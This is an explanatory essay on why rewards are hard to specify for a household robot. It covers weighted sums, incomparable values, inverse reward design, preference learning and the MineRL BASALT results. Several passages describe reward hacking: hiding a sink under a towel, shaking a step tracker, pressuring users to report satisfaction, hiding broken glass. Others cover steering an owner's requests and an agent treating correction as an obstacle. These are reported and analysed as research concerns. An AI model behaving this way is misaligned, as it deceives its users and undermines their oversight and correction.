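The engineer might ask the owner to choose between a spotless kitchen with no dinner and a hot dinner in a messy kitchen. The owner may answer that it depends on who is coming, or that they will know when they get home. Neither answer helps the engineer, who has to finish the reward this afternoon.

Answers like these suggest an argument against fixing rewards in advance. It has four premises:

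1. People value several things at once.
2. They will not trade some of these things at a fixed rate.
3. The right trade depends on the context.
4. People settle much of what they want only when the case arises.

The conclusion is that no single number fixed in advance can capture what a person wants.

People value several things at once. The owner wants clean dishes, an intact vase and sorted letters. A weighted sum can combine any number of measurements, so having several wants does not by itself make a reward hard to specify. Wants can also depend on context. The robot may clatter pans at noon but not while a baby is asleep next door, and the engineer can handle that by including the baby in the state. The difficulty therefore depends mostly on whether people trade one want against another at fixed rates, and on how much they have decided about what they want before the robot starts work.

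### A kitchen robot that wants only cleanliness

David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton defended using a single number as the reward in their 2021 paper *Reward is Enough*. Their hypothesis, as given in McGill University course slides of the same name, is that all attributes of intelligence "can be understood as subserving the maximization of reward". On this view, an agent acquires perception, memory and language because they help it get more reward.

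According to *Reward is not enough* (2022), a set of slides written as a critical reply, *Reward is enough* predicts that a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would develop advanced perception. That seems plausible, since a robot that can't tell a dirty plate from a clean one can't keep a kitchen clean. The slides also cite the Go program AlphaGo. Earlier researchers had treated patterns, tactics and endgames as separate problems, but AlphaGo pursued only wins and learned them all together.

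This is a claim about where intelligence comes from, whereas Sutton's reward hypothesis is about whether rewards can express goals. Slides from McGill University (2022) list the two separately. The claim about intelligence could be true even of a reward that nobody would want an agent to maximise. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) quotes another of the paper's examples, in which an agent earns 1 point for each round pebble it collects. To collect more, it might learn about tides, invent tools and found a corporation. The agent would be very intelligent, but it would collect far more pebbles than its owner wanted. Similarly, a robot that maximised cleanliness might become clever enough to stop anyone from cooking.

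Silver and his co-authors write that a single reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives", and they suggest other rewards for the kitchen robot, such as how healthily its user eats or how much positive feedback the user gives. Healthy eating conflicts with keeping the kitchen clean, because cooking a healthy meal makes a mess. Vamplew and colleagues point out that a robot with a single reward has to pursue one of these aims or some combination of them.

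The McGill slides also describe coming up with the right reward as "surprisingly easy" under certain circumstances, citing 2021 work by Abel, Dabney and colleagues. But the algorithm in that work needs a list of acceptable policies, and nobody has such a list for tasks in a kitchen.

### Dinner or a tidy kitchen

Vamplew and colleagues propose giving the agent a vector reward, a list with one number for each objective. The agent learns how its actions affect every objective, and a separate utility function represents how much the user values each combination of results.

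Suppose the robot has an hour, and the owner wants both dinner and a tidy kitchen. An elaborate dinner uses every pan and leaves no time for washing up. A deep clean leaves no time to cook. The robot can also make soup and wipe the counters, which does a modest job of both, although switching between the two wastes some time. The table scores each plan from 0 to 10 on each objective, then combines the scores using three pairs of weights:

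| Plan | Dinner | Tidiness | Weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elaborate dinner | 10 | 0 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Deep clean | 0 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Soup and a quick wipe | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

This owner judges an evening by whichever part went worse, so they prefer the soup. But no weighted sum would rank the soup first. If the weights add up to 1, at least one is 0.5 or more, so at least one of the extreme plans scores 5 or more, while the soup always scores 4.

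Tossing a coin between the two extreme plans would not help this owner. The robot would average 5 on each objective, which looks better than the soup, but every evening the owner would either go hungry or eat in a mess.

The example counts against weighted sums, but not against single-number rewards in general. The engineer could wait until the end of the hour and then give the robot the lower of its two scores as its reward. The soup would earn 4 and the other plans 0, so an ordinary scalar reward can select the soup. In a summary of their argument, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley accept that such non-linear formulas are possible, but object that something outside the agent then has to keep the separate scores, and that the reward is sparse because the agent receives none until the end.

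They also report that in their work on side effects, single-objective agents were sometimes much harder to tune for safe behaviour than multi-objective agents. However, vector methods generally need more computation, and the extra amount grows with the number of objectives.

### Does choosing mean ranking?

After a talk by Vamplew's group in 2015, Sutton stated that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". The best argument for this view is probably that a robot with three plans and time for only one in effect ranks the plan it picks above the others.

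Vamplew and colleagues concede that their agents also turn the vector into a single number before acting, but the agents do this internally, after receiving the separate scores. An owner who comes home to a mess can therefore check the robot's records, see that it scored 10 for dinner and 0 for tidiness, and ask for a different trade-off.

Every agent makes choices, but this also reveals little about what people want. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that many kinds of behaviour, including doing nothing, trivially maximise some utility function. If the robot puts the letters in the drawer, anyone can invent a score that is highest for the drawer. But the owner may not have wanted the letters there, the robot's next choice may not fit the same score, and an engineer might not have been able to write that score beforehand.

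Sutton is right that a robot can't act without settling the trade-off it faces. But that doesn't mean an engineer must settle every future trade-off in advance, or that the owner already has a ranking for the engineer to copy.

### Being indifferent and being unable to compare

Suppose the robot has a spare hour. It could mount a grandmother's letters in an album or cook for a neighbour who is ill. The owner can't say which is better.

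The owner can be unable to choose between the album and the meal without valuing them equally. If they were worth exactly the same to the owner, any small improvement to one would make it the better choice. But suppose the robot could also add captions to the album. The owner agrees that captions would improve it, but still can't say whether the captioned album is better than the meal.

No set of numbers can represent these answers. Let the plain album be worth a, the captioned album b and the meal m. The captions are an improvement, so b is greater than a. If having no preference means that two values are equal, then a = m and b = m. It follows that a = b, which contradicts b being greater than a.

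The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, in its 2025 revision, illustrates the small improvement argument with Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and a slightly improved legal career still doesn't seem better than the musical one.

Chang's *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability* separates two ideas that people often confuse. Two things are incommensurable if no common unit measures the value of both. They are incomparable if no positive comparison holds between them, such as one being better or both being equally good. Things can be incommensurable and still comparable. For example, there may be no unit for both a family's safety and a clean mug, but safety obviously matters more. Chang adds that every comparison must be made in some respect. The album may be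 better for preserving family history and the meal better for helping other people, but the owner struggles to decide which is better overall.

A scalar reward leaves no room for incomparability, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) use Chang's work to make this point about the completeness axiom in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*. They ask designers to recognise what they give up by using a scalar reward and to stay open to other ways of describing goals, but not to abandon rewards.

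Philosophers disagree about whether anything is truly incomparable. Some think the owner merely lacks information. Others think "better" is vague here, as "bald" is vague for a man with thinning hair. Chang argues that two things can be comparable even if neither is better and they are not equal, a fourth relation called parity.

The explanation affects what the robot should do. If the owner lacks information, the robot can find out whether the neighbour has already eaten. If the album and the meal are on a par, more facts may never show which is better, so the robot should leave the choice to the owner.

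Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people had incomplete preferences of this kind. They also think a single number can be reasonable in narrow settings such as buying groceries, where people willingly trade quality against price. Most decisions at the sink probably involve similar trade-offs. Incomparability is a bigger problem for a general-purpose agent, because its owner will also ask for help with things like family letters and sick neighbours.

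A common objection is that an agent with gaps in its preferences can be exploited. Suppose the robot plans to make the captioned album. Someone suggests the meal instead, and the robot agrees because it has no preference between the two. Someone then suggests the plain album instead of the meal, and the robot agrees for the same reason, so it ends up making a plain album when it could have made the captioned one.

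Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that an agent can avoid this by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already turned down. The robot could still switch to the meal, but would then refuse the plain album because it had given up the captioned one. This seems a good answer, but the robot has to remember past offers, so its choice depends on more than the current step.

### Gaps that courts and custom fill

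Even an owner who could answer every question would not have thought about most of the situations that might come up in the kitchen. This is the most serious difficulty for a reward fixed in advance, because the engineer can't write decisions into the reward that nobody has made yet.

Employers have the same trouble with people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a reward function to a contract. In economic theory, an ideal contract specifies what the worker receives for every action in every situation, but real contracts are full of gaps. A promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, yet it doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop. Several of the reasons for gaps in contracts apply to rewards too, as these kitchen examples show:

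| Why contracts have gaps | The same problem in the kitchen |
| --- | --- |
| The parties don't think of every case | The engineer forgets the vase |
| Working out and writing every term costs too much | Rules for every kind of letter would take longer to write than the letters take to sort |
| A court could not verify what happened | No sensor can tell whether the owner would still use the milk |
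| The parties plan to renegotiate when they know more | The owner will decide about the milk after hearing whether guests are coming |

The gap in the last row, unlike the others, is deliberate. Even if the owner could decide about the milk now, they would decide better later.

Contracts work despite their gaps because the law, social pressure and people's own consciences fill them. Suppose the owner hires a person to carry boxes across a room and pays for each box. The contract does not mention vases, but if one is in the way, the worker walks around it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that the contract also has implied terms, which give the worker reasons not to break the vase. If the worker broke it, a court might order them to pay for it, the owner might fire them and warn other employers, and they would probably feel ashamed.

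A reward function has nothing like this behind it to fill its gaps.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a robot needs to predict which actions the community would condemn, and to count that condemnation against those actions. They think writing the missing norms into the reward is as impossible as writing a complete contract. The right answer about the vase also changes with the circumstances. If the boxes hold medical equipment that injured people urgently need, nobody will care about a broken vase. But if the vase is sacred, and the injured people believe that breaking it would anger the gods and slow their recovery, the answer may change again.

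This explains well why gaps are normal and why better drafting won't remove them, but it is less convincing as a remedy. A penalty for predicted condemnation is another term in the reward, so somebody has to choose its weight, and the robot's predictions can be wrong. The worker, by contrast, already fears losing the job before the owner chooses any weights.

Economists who study contracts also warn about rewarding whatever is easy to measure. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, they may neglect things the tests miss, so a fixed salary can work better. Likewise, an engineer who can count clean dishes but can't reliably measure how gently the agent handles them might do better to give a smaller reward for clean dishes.

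Sometimes an unstated preference starts to matter too suddenly for anyone to state it. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a parrot getting loose in an automated factory, where the control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. If the system can't reach a responsible person, it should try to shut down safely. If the parrot flies into the production line, the system has to act immediately and then report what it did so that people can review the decision.

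### The norms of a good assistant

The engineer could handle context by giving the robot a different reward for each kind of request. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write this as R(s, c), where s is the state and c is the context, such as the owner's latest instruction. They warn that if the robot adds up its rewards across contexts, it will prefer some contexts to others. Suppose tidying earns 10 points an hour and watering the plants earns 30. The robot can then gain 20 points an hour by persuading the owner that the plants need attention.

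Incomparability could be useful here. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest an agent that has preferences only between trajectories with the same sequence of requests. It would try to tidy well when asked to tidy, but would have no reason to influence what its owner asked for. They say it remains unclear how to build such agents at scale.

They also propose that a general-purpose assistant should aim to meet the standards people expect of its role, rather than maximise the satisfaction of one person's preferences. A good assistant doesn't assume that what someone wanted in one setting applies in another. It helps the person make hard choices without pretending to know which option is best. It pays attention to the values behind a request and refuses to harm other people.

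A human housekeeper already works roughly like this. They don't read the owner's letters, they ask before throwing away something that might be an heirloom, and they don't use the neighbour's bin without permission. They would behave this way even if the owner had never mentioned any of it.

This makes part of the specification easier, because many of these norms are the same in every home and an engineer can work them out once. But the robot can't work out from housekeeping norms where a particular owner keeps the cups, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an assistant must still learn each user's preferences. Somebody also has to decide what the norms are, and the researchers think society should do this collectively.

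The robot then has to learn the norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe training assistants on people's judgments of good assistance. Existing methods of this kind usually still turn such judgments into a reward, but here the reward would measure how well the robot performed its role. I expect people to agree more about how well it did that than about how much they like the result, though Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer no experiment that tests this.

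### Households that disagree and owners who change their minds

Many kitchens have more than one owner. Suppose one partner wants to keep the vase and the other wants to give it away.

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that seems to determine what the robot should do. It assumes that each person's preferences and the robot's satisfy the classical axioms, that everyone shares the same beliefs about what is likely to happen, and that the robot prefers one option to another whenever everyone in the household does. Under these assumptions, the robot's utility must be a weighted sum of the household members' utilities.

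But it does not supply the weights. Suppose the first partner values keeping the vase at 6, the second values giving it away at 4, and each values the other option at 0. With equal weights, the robot keeps the vase. If all the second partner's utilities are doubled, they still describe the same preferences, because a person's choices don't depend on the scale, but giving the vase away now wins by 8 to 6. The engineer can't find the right scale for comparing the partners by asking each of them to make more choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that comparisons between people need a further moral justification, which utility theory can't provide.

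Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that adding up preferences is sometimes the wrong procedure. Most users might enjoy a language model that writes copyrighted stories, but it could still be right to give the copyright holders a veto. Similarly, if the letters on a household's counter belong to one person, that person can refuse to have them thrown away, even if everyone else wants the counter clear. They favour standards that the people affected could agree on, an approach related to contractualism in moral philosophy. Later work such as *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) also takes up contractualism.

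An owner's preferences can also change over time. Vamplew and colleagues argue that this favours vector rewards, because an agent trained on a single number has to learn a new policy when the reward changes. A robot that has learned about dinner and tidiness separately can switch to the deep clean as soon as the owner starts to care more about tidiness. This works only for objectives already in the reward vector. If the owner starts worrying about the electricity bill, the robot still has to learn how its actions affect the bill.

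Some changes of mind are easy to accommodate because they come from better information, and the robot can aim for what its owner would want if they knew more. For example, an owner who wants sour milk poured away may change their mind on learning that it makes good pancakes. Other changes don't come from better information. An owner who takes up minimalism may no longer want their vase, but may want it back in a year.

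Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see no simple rule for weighing past, present and future preferences against one another. Following only the present ones is also risky, because a robot might try to change them to make its owner easier to please, for example by getting the owner to stop minding clutter.

The norms of a role give some guidance even here. A sensible housekeeper who heard that the owner no longer wanted the vase might put it in a cupboard for a month before giving it away.

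## Learning the reward from people

Methods that learn a reward from people rely on people's ability to demonstrate and recognise good work that they can't define. A homeowner who can't define a tidy kitchen can still tidy one, and can say which of two kitchens is tidier. A new housekeeper can learn the job without a formula by watching how the owner does things, hearing which jobs turned out better than others, and reading the owner's notes with some common sense.

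Learning from human preferences emerged for domains where designing a reward function is hard, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) write that reinforcement learning usually treats the written reward as the only source of truth about every situation the agent could meet. For learning from human feedback, they would instead treat it as one, possibly flawed, piece of evidence about what the designer wants, and add other evidence such as demonstrations and comparisons.

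### Watching someone do the job

A robot that only copied its owner's movements would struggle in a kitchen with a different layout and could never do better than the owner. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give these as reasons to infer the owner's reward instead. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour, reversing ordinary reinforcement learning, which finds behaviour that suits a given reward.

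The early algorithms, from 2000 and 2004, searched for the reward under which the person's policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Most later work follows a 2008 method by Brian Ziebart and colleagues that allows for the person's mistakes. It assumes that a person takes each trajectory with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its return, so better trajectories are more likely but bad ones are still possible.

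Take an owner carrying a box across the room with the vase. The direct route takes 15 steps and breaks the vase, the way round takes 17, and each step costs 1 point. The robot doesn't know how much the owner minds a broken vase:

| Cost of breaking the vase | Return, direct route | Return, way round | Chance that the owner goes round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −15 | −17 | 12% |
| 5 | −20 | −17 | 95% |
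| 50 | −65 | −17 | almost 100% |

If the robot initially thinks that penalties of 0 and 5 are equally likely, seeing the owner walk round the vase once raises the probability of 5 to 89%. But ten such walks would favour a penalty of 50 over a penalty of 5 by only about 1.6 to 1. The robot quickly learns that the vase matters, but little about how much, even though the size of the penalty determines how much risk it will take. To learn the size, it would have to see the owner accept a much longer detour.

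The method also assumes that mistakes are random. An owner who forgets to wipe the hob every night looks like someone who wants a greasy hob. Armstrong and Mindermann note that such repeated mistakes distort the inference, which limits the method on tasks that people find difficult.

### Choosing between two runs

Comparing two finished kitchens takes less effort than cleaning one, and people can often judge work that they could not do themselves. The usual way to learn from comparisons is to fit a reward model, a learned function that predicts the reward people would give. The owner watches two runs, A and B, and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the model's scores into a probability for that choice:

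P(owner prefers A) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

Here R(A) is the total reward that the model predicts for run A. Equal totals give a 50% probability that a person chooses A, a lead of 1 point for A gives 73%, and a lead of 3 points gives 95%. Training adjusts the model to assign higher probabilities to the choices people made.

A very simple reward model might have two weights, 0.5 for each clean dish and 0 for letters in the bin. In run A, the robot washes six dishes and leaves the letters alone. In run B, it washes eight and throws the letters away. The model scores the runs 3 and 4, so it gives the owner a 27% chance of preferring A. The owner does prefer A, which leaves an error of 0.73. The update changes each weight by a step size, here 0.1, times this error, times the difference between the two runs:

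| | A minus B | Old weight | Change | New weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each clean dish | −2 | 0.5 | −0.15 | 0.35 |
| Letters in the bin | −1 | 0 | −0.07 | −0.07 |

The model now gives A a 35% chance, which is an improvement, but partly for the wrong reason. The owner has nothing against clean dishes, and the model's reward for them fell only because the run with the discarded letters had more of them. Comparing runs that differ only in the number of clean dishes would correct this. A real reward model is usually a neural network that takes images as input instead of counts, so it can make the same error with many more features.

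The agent then trains on the model's rewards, people compare some of its new runs, and the cycle repeats. The approach has worked well for text. Shah and colleagues cite 2020 research that combined imitation with comparisons to train a language model to summarise articles, a task where the important details depend heavily on context.

The formula assumes a single scale, so it treats an owner who can't rank the captioned album against the neighbour's meal as if they found the two equally good.

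### Reading a written reward less literally

An engineer who writes a reward is also giving evidence about what they want. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, have the robot ask what the engineer probably meant, given the situations they had in mind. The main assumption is that engineers tend to write rewards that produce good results in the environment they design for:

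P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the average true return of the behaviour that the written reward produces in that environment, and β is higher for more reliable engineers. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to infer the probable true rewards from the written one.

In the kitchen, let a finished job be worth 8 points and a detour round the vase cost 0.2. The engineer can write a reward with or without a penalty for breaking the vase. With β = 1, the formula gives these chances that they leave the penalty out:

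| Kitchen the engineer had in mind | If the vase doesn't matter | If breaking it costs 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No vase | 50% | 50% |
| Vase in the way | 55% | 0.8% |

If the engineer was thinking of a kitchen without a vase, the missing penalty is no evidence of whether they mind losing one, and the robot should remain unsure. If the kitchen they had in mind had a vase in the way and they still wrote no penalty, the odds are about 67 to 1 that they don't mind losing it. A robot that takes the reward literally acts in both cases as if the engineer doesn't mind.

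Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a grid world called Lavaland. The engineer expects only dirt, grass and a target, and writes a reward that favors reaching the target and crossing dirt rather than grass. In the test maps, lava also covers about 5% of the squares. The robot samples a set of plausible true rewards and plans for the worst of them at each step, because planning for their average would ignore its uncertainty about which one is right.

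This robot avoided the lava far more reliably than one that followed the written reward. It did so even when it had no lava detector and saw each square only as a list of 50 numbers. In another version, two sensors always agreed during design, but lava looked like the target to only one of them. The robot went to the real target, where both sensors agreed. The same reasoning might have made the robot with the towel less likely to accept a sink that looked clean on camera but still weighed as much as eight dishes.

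The method did worse when the robot first had to sort each square into one of the engineer's categories, because it could then mistake lava for a target. Planning for the worst case also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things even when they are good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold. They expect that asking the engineer follow-up questions will be essential.

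*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, lists what the robot must already know, including the rewards the engineer was choosing among and how an agent would behave under each. The assumption about engineers is harder to accept, because in the Hungry Thirsty experiment about half the experts wrote an invalid reward for the environment they were working on, and most made the same mistake of scoring each moment separately. A lower β allows for more errors, but only random ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their error model is simple and leave systematic errors to future work.

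### The waterfall test

Lavaland has a true reward that the researchers wrote, which makes results easy to measure but avoids the original problem of rewards that are hard to specify. Standard tests can also overrate agents. Shah and colleagues point out that an agent that plays an Atari game badly often gets stuck or dies, so even agents driven only by curiosity, with no reward, tend to score well. In one simulated hopping task, an agent that received the same reward at every step reached about a third of expert performance, because staying upright earns points.

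They designed the MineRL BASALT competition to avoid this. It takes place in Minecraft, where players pursue so many different goals that an agent can infer little from the game itself about which one to aim for. The four tasks are finding a cave, making a waterfall and photographing it, penning two animals of the same kind, and building a house in the style of a village. In the waterfall task, the agent must make "a beautiful waterfall" and take "a scenic picture" of it. In the house task, it must not harm the village, and the organisers added examples of harm, such as taking animals from existing pens.

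Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, report on the 2022 competition, which attracted 63 teams. The organisers supplied descriptions of the tasks, recordings of people doing them and a model already trained to play Minecraft, but no reward. For the finalists, they reran the training with at most ten hours of human feedback across all four tasks. Judges then watched videos of two agents attempting the same task and chose the better one. A rating system for games turned 3,049 of these judgments into scores, which show how the agents compare with one another and not how much of a task they completed:

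| Entry | Approach | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human expert 2 | | 2.43 |
| Human expert 1 | | 2.17 |
| GoUp (winner) | Hand-written scripts and trained detectors | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second) | Copying actions from similar recorded situations | 0.13 |
| Organisers' baseline | Imitation | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | Imitation and learning from preferences | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | Imitation and learning from preferences | −0.38 |
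| Random actions | | −1.35 |

GoUp's team labelled thousands of images to train detectors for caves, animals, flat ground and mountain tops. Scripts then controlled what the agent did when it found one, including how it built each pillar, wall and door of the house. So people still specified much of the task by hand, as a procedure instead of a reward.

A team called KAIROS won the first MineRL BASALT competition, in 2021, with scripts and a classifier trained on about 82,000 labelled images (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022, *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*). In 2022, KAIROS followed the spirit of the competition and learned a reward from people's choices between videos. It won a research prize but finished slightly below the baseline.

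These results are poor evidence that learning from preferences fails in general. Only two of the listed entries used it, their scores are too close to the baseline's for the order to mean much, and ten hours of feedback is very little for four tasks. KABasalt's main contribution was getting existing pieces of software to work together. Milani and colleagues also say that the 2022 agents differed mainly in whether they could place blocks and act coherently. An agent that can't place blocks will score badly even if it has learned what people find beautiful.

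The competition is better evidence that people can judge such work without a written reward. The judges put both experts far ahead of every program on all four tasks. They found it harder to choose between the programs, and called a draw in 28% of the comparisons for the cave task and 44% for the animal pen.

Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) wrote in *BEDD*, a dataset built from the competitions, that no agent had yet matched human performance. Much more capable agents now exist. For example, the best robots in the BEHAVIOR Challenge improved greatly between 2025 and 2026. But their tasks came with written goal conditions, so the gains don't show how well a current agent would do at making a waterfall beautiful.

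### When the agent finds the model's mistakes

Another team in the 2021 competition, NotYourRL, trained a reward model that predicted the preferred clip more than 80% of the time on all four tasks. Training an agent on it produced no visible improvement, so the team left it out of their final entry. To save time, they had generated the preferences automatically, ranking human clips above the agent's, the agent's above random ones, and later clips above earlier ones. A model can predict many of these preferences by learning to tell human play from a program's, without learning what makes a good waterfall. Shah and colleagues think real human judgments would probably have helped.

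Better data does not remove the problem entirely, because an agent looks for whatever the reward model scores highest. For example, people might test a reward model for kitchens on 1,000 runs, with true scores from 0 to 10. The model scores 999 of them exactly right, but it gives 100 to a run that deserves 0, in which a towel covers the sink. Its average error is only 0.1 points, but an agent trained on it will cover the sink every time and get a true score of 0.

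In 2024, Fluri and colleagues analysed this mismatch in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They proved that a reward model with a low enough expected error on its test data guarantees a good policy. But for any fixed level of error, however small, some realistic sets of data still allow a very bad policy. The error is an average over the situations in the data, and training moves the agent towards other situations. They also showed that similar problems remain when training penalises the agent for straying from its original policy, a common precaution with language models.

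The natural fix is to keep collecting comparisons as the agent changes. Once the owner has seen and rejected the towel over the sink a few times, its score will fall. This works as long as people keep watching and can recognise the trick on video. Detergent left on a dish that looks clean is harder to spot than the towel.

### Feedback based on mistaken beliefs

People can also give misleading feedback because they are wrong about how the world works. An owner who believes that dishwashers ruin steel pans will stop the robot from loading them. The reward model will then score hand-washing as good in itself, although the owner only wants undamaged pans.

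In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang ran a randomised trial with 211 people, mostly undergraduates, to test whether beliefs have this effect. Participants helped plan a route for an elf called Elfie, who had to reach a cookie without falling into holes. The researchers told some participants that the ground was stable and others that it was slippery near the edges. The goal was the same for everyone, and nobody saw Elfie carry out a plan.

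Participants rated how likely Elfie was to slip on a route along the edge. They then gave feedback by choosing between two routes, dragging points on a route to correct it, and placing obstacles to stop Elfie and force a new plan. People who thought the ground was slippery favoured longer, safer routes. The part of the effect that passed through their ratings was about 0.6 standard deviations in maps that looked like dry grass and about 0.3 in maps that looked icy. The researchers found no significant difference between the three kinds of feedback, so replacing comparisons with corrections would probably not solve the problem.

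The instructions also affected feedback in ways that the ratings did not capture, perhaps because one rating is a crude measure of what someone believes. The researchers assigned the instructions at random but could not assign the beliefs, so their estimate of how much the beliefs themselves mattered is less certain. The instructions were also much blunter than most real misunderstandings. Still, the basic finding is hard to doubt, since anyone would choose a different path if they thought the ground was icy.

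One remedy, which Gong and Zhang proposed in 2020, is to have the robot estimate the owner's beliefs along with their reward. Another is to let the owner watch what happens. But Shaheen and colleagues warn that a cautious person may never allow the action that would prove them wrong. For example, an owner who always stops the robot will never see a pan come out of the dishwasher undamaged.

### One behaviour, many explanations

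Estimating a person's beliefs and wants together adds another unknown, and Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour alone is not enough to determine even two. They describe a person as a reward, R, and a planner, p, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes every bias and bad habit. The robot sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R).

An owner leaves the dishes in the sink every night. Perhaps they want clean dishes but keep putting off the washing. Perhaps they like dirty dishes and are acting sensibly. They may want nothing at all and be following a routine, or they may hate dirty dishes and be so irrational that they always do the opposite of what they want. All four explanations predict the same behaviour every night.

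The first theorem is that for any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The one-line proof uses a planner that produces the policy whatever the reward is. Ordinary ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning shrinks as the robot observes the person in more environments, such as ones where the owner faces longer detours around the vase. More observations don't reduce the ambiguity in the theorem, which already assumes that the robot can predict everything the person will do.

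A scientist would normally prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and show that this does not help. Given a program for the person's policy, a few extra lines produce any of these explanations:

| Planner | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| Follows the policy whatever the reward is | 0 for everything |
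| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what the policy does, 0 otherwise |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what the policy does, 0 otherwise |

All three are about as short as an explanation can be. A sensible account of the owner is probably longer, because it would have to state how strong each of the owner's biases is, though Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture this. They prove that reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward hardly changes the length. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish an owner who wants clean dishes from one who wants the opposite and always fails to get it.

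If we assume nothing about the planner, then whatever the robot does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward that fits the evidence.

People work out what others want all the time, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" that do not come from observation alone. One example is the assumption that someone who gasps when a vase falls probably did not want it to fall. A designer can build in these assumptions and learn the rest from data. Earlier research did this for particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and inferred a person's preferences at the same time.

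This seems a good answer for most housework, where it is safe to assume that adults can load a dishwasher and that they break plates by accident. It is weaker where people disagree about what is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which such judgments varied between cultures and individuals, and changed when researchers argued with the participants. An owner who keeps thirty years of letters may be sentimental, or may just be unable to face sorting them. Their own children might disagree about which it is, and whether the robot offers to throw the letters away depends on which it assumes.

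### Measuring the results instead

David Silver and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote *Reward is Enough*, raise a different objection to human feedback in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that raters usually judge an action before anyone knows its consequences. For example, an expert might rate a cake recipe by reading it, before anyone bakes the cake. An agent trained on such ratings can't discover a recipe that is better than the expert thinks it is.

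They propose grounded rewards, which come from what actually happens after the agent acts. Someone could bake the cake and say whether it tasted good. A health assistant's reward could come from its user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor's from exam results. This would help with the mistaken beliefs in Elfie's world, because a reward based on whether the pans survived the dishwasher does not depend on what the owner expected.

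Silver and Sutton accept that pursuing one such signal would not give people a general-purpose agent they could steer. They sketch a solution with two levels. A neural network takes in the agent's interactions with its user and surroundings, and outputs a single reward. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user then reports how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts how the network selects and combines the signals. In this way, a small amount of human feedback could direct a large amount of learning. According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, they also argue that agents in the real world could notice unintended consequences and adjust, and that slow processes such as medical trials would limit how fast things could go wrong.

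Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that powerful agents may well learn mainly from experience, but does not agree that rewarding them with a mixture of measurements and user feedback would make them do what users want. If the reward depends on steps counted by a wearable tracker, the agent can attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If the reward includes the user's reported satisfaction, the agent can pressure the user into reporting more of it. Adjusting the mixture doesn't help if every available mixture has a flaw like this.

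Silver and Sutton could reply that the user would notice the paint shaker and complain, and the network would then give less weight to steps. Byrnes grants that this cycle of training, noticing and correcting works today, but he expects it to fail once an agent plans well enough to treat correction as an obstacle to its goal. Limiting the agent to short-term goals would reduce the danger but also remove the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

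A related difficulty arises even when the agent isn't very intelligent. Byrnes's *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) compares a penalty for lying with a penalty for getting caught lying. In practice they are the same, because the reward can respond only to lies that someone detects. A kitchen robot that loses points whenever the owner finds a broken glass could learn either to be careful or to hide the pieces.

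Byrnes's prediction that such agents would be callous towards people, and would harm them given the chance, is much more speculative than the tracker example. It depends on agents far more capable than a cleaning robot, and on nobody finding a better reward before those agents are built. Byrnes thinks a solution probably exists but says nobody has one yet. Silver does not claim to have one either, and says in a podcast Byrnes quotes that an "enormous amount of research" remains to make this kind of system safe. Silver has since founded a laboratory, Ineffable Intelligence, to build a system that learns entirely from its own experience, according to Huang and Lin's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement from one of the laboratory's investors.

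In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes also expects trouble because programmers write reward functions in code, not in natural language. Silver and Sutton's network would start from the user's words, but it would have to understand what the user meant by "improve my fitness" before it could choose the right signals.

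## Stating the task in language

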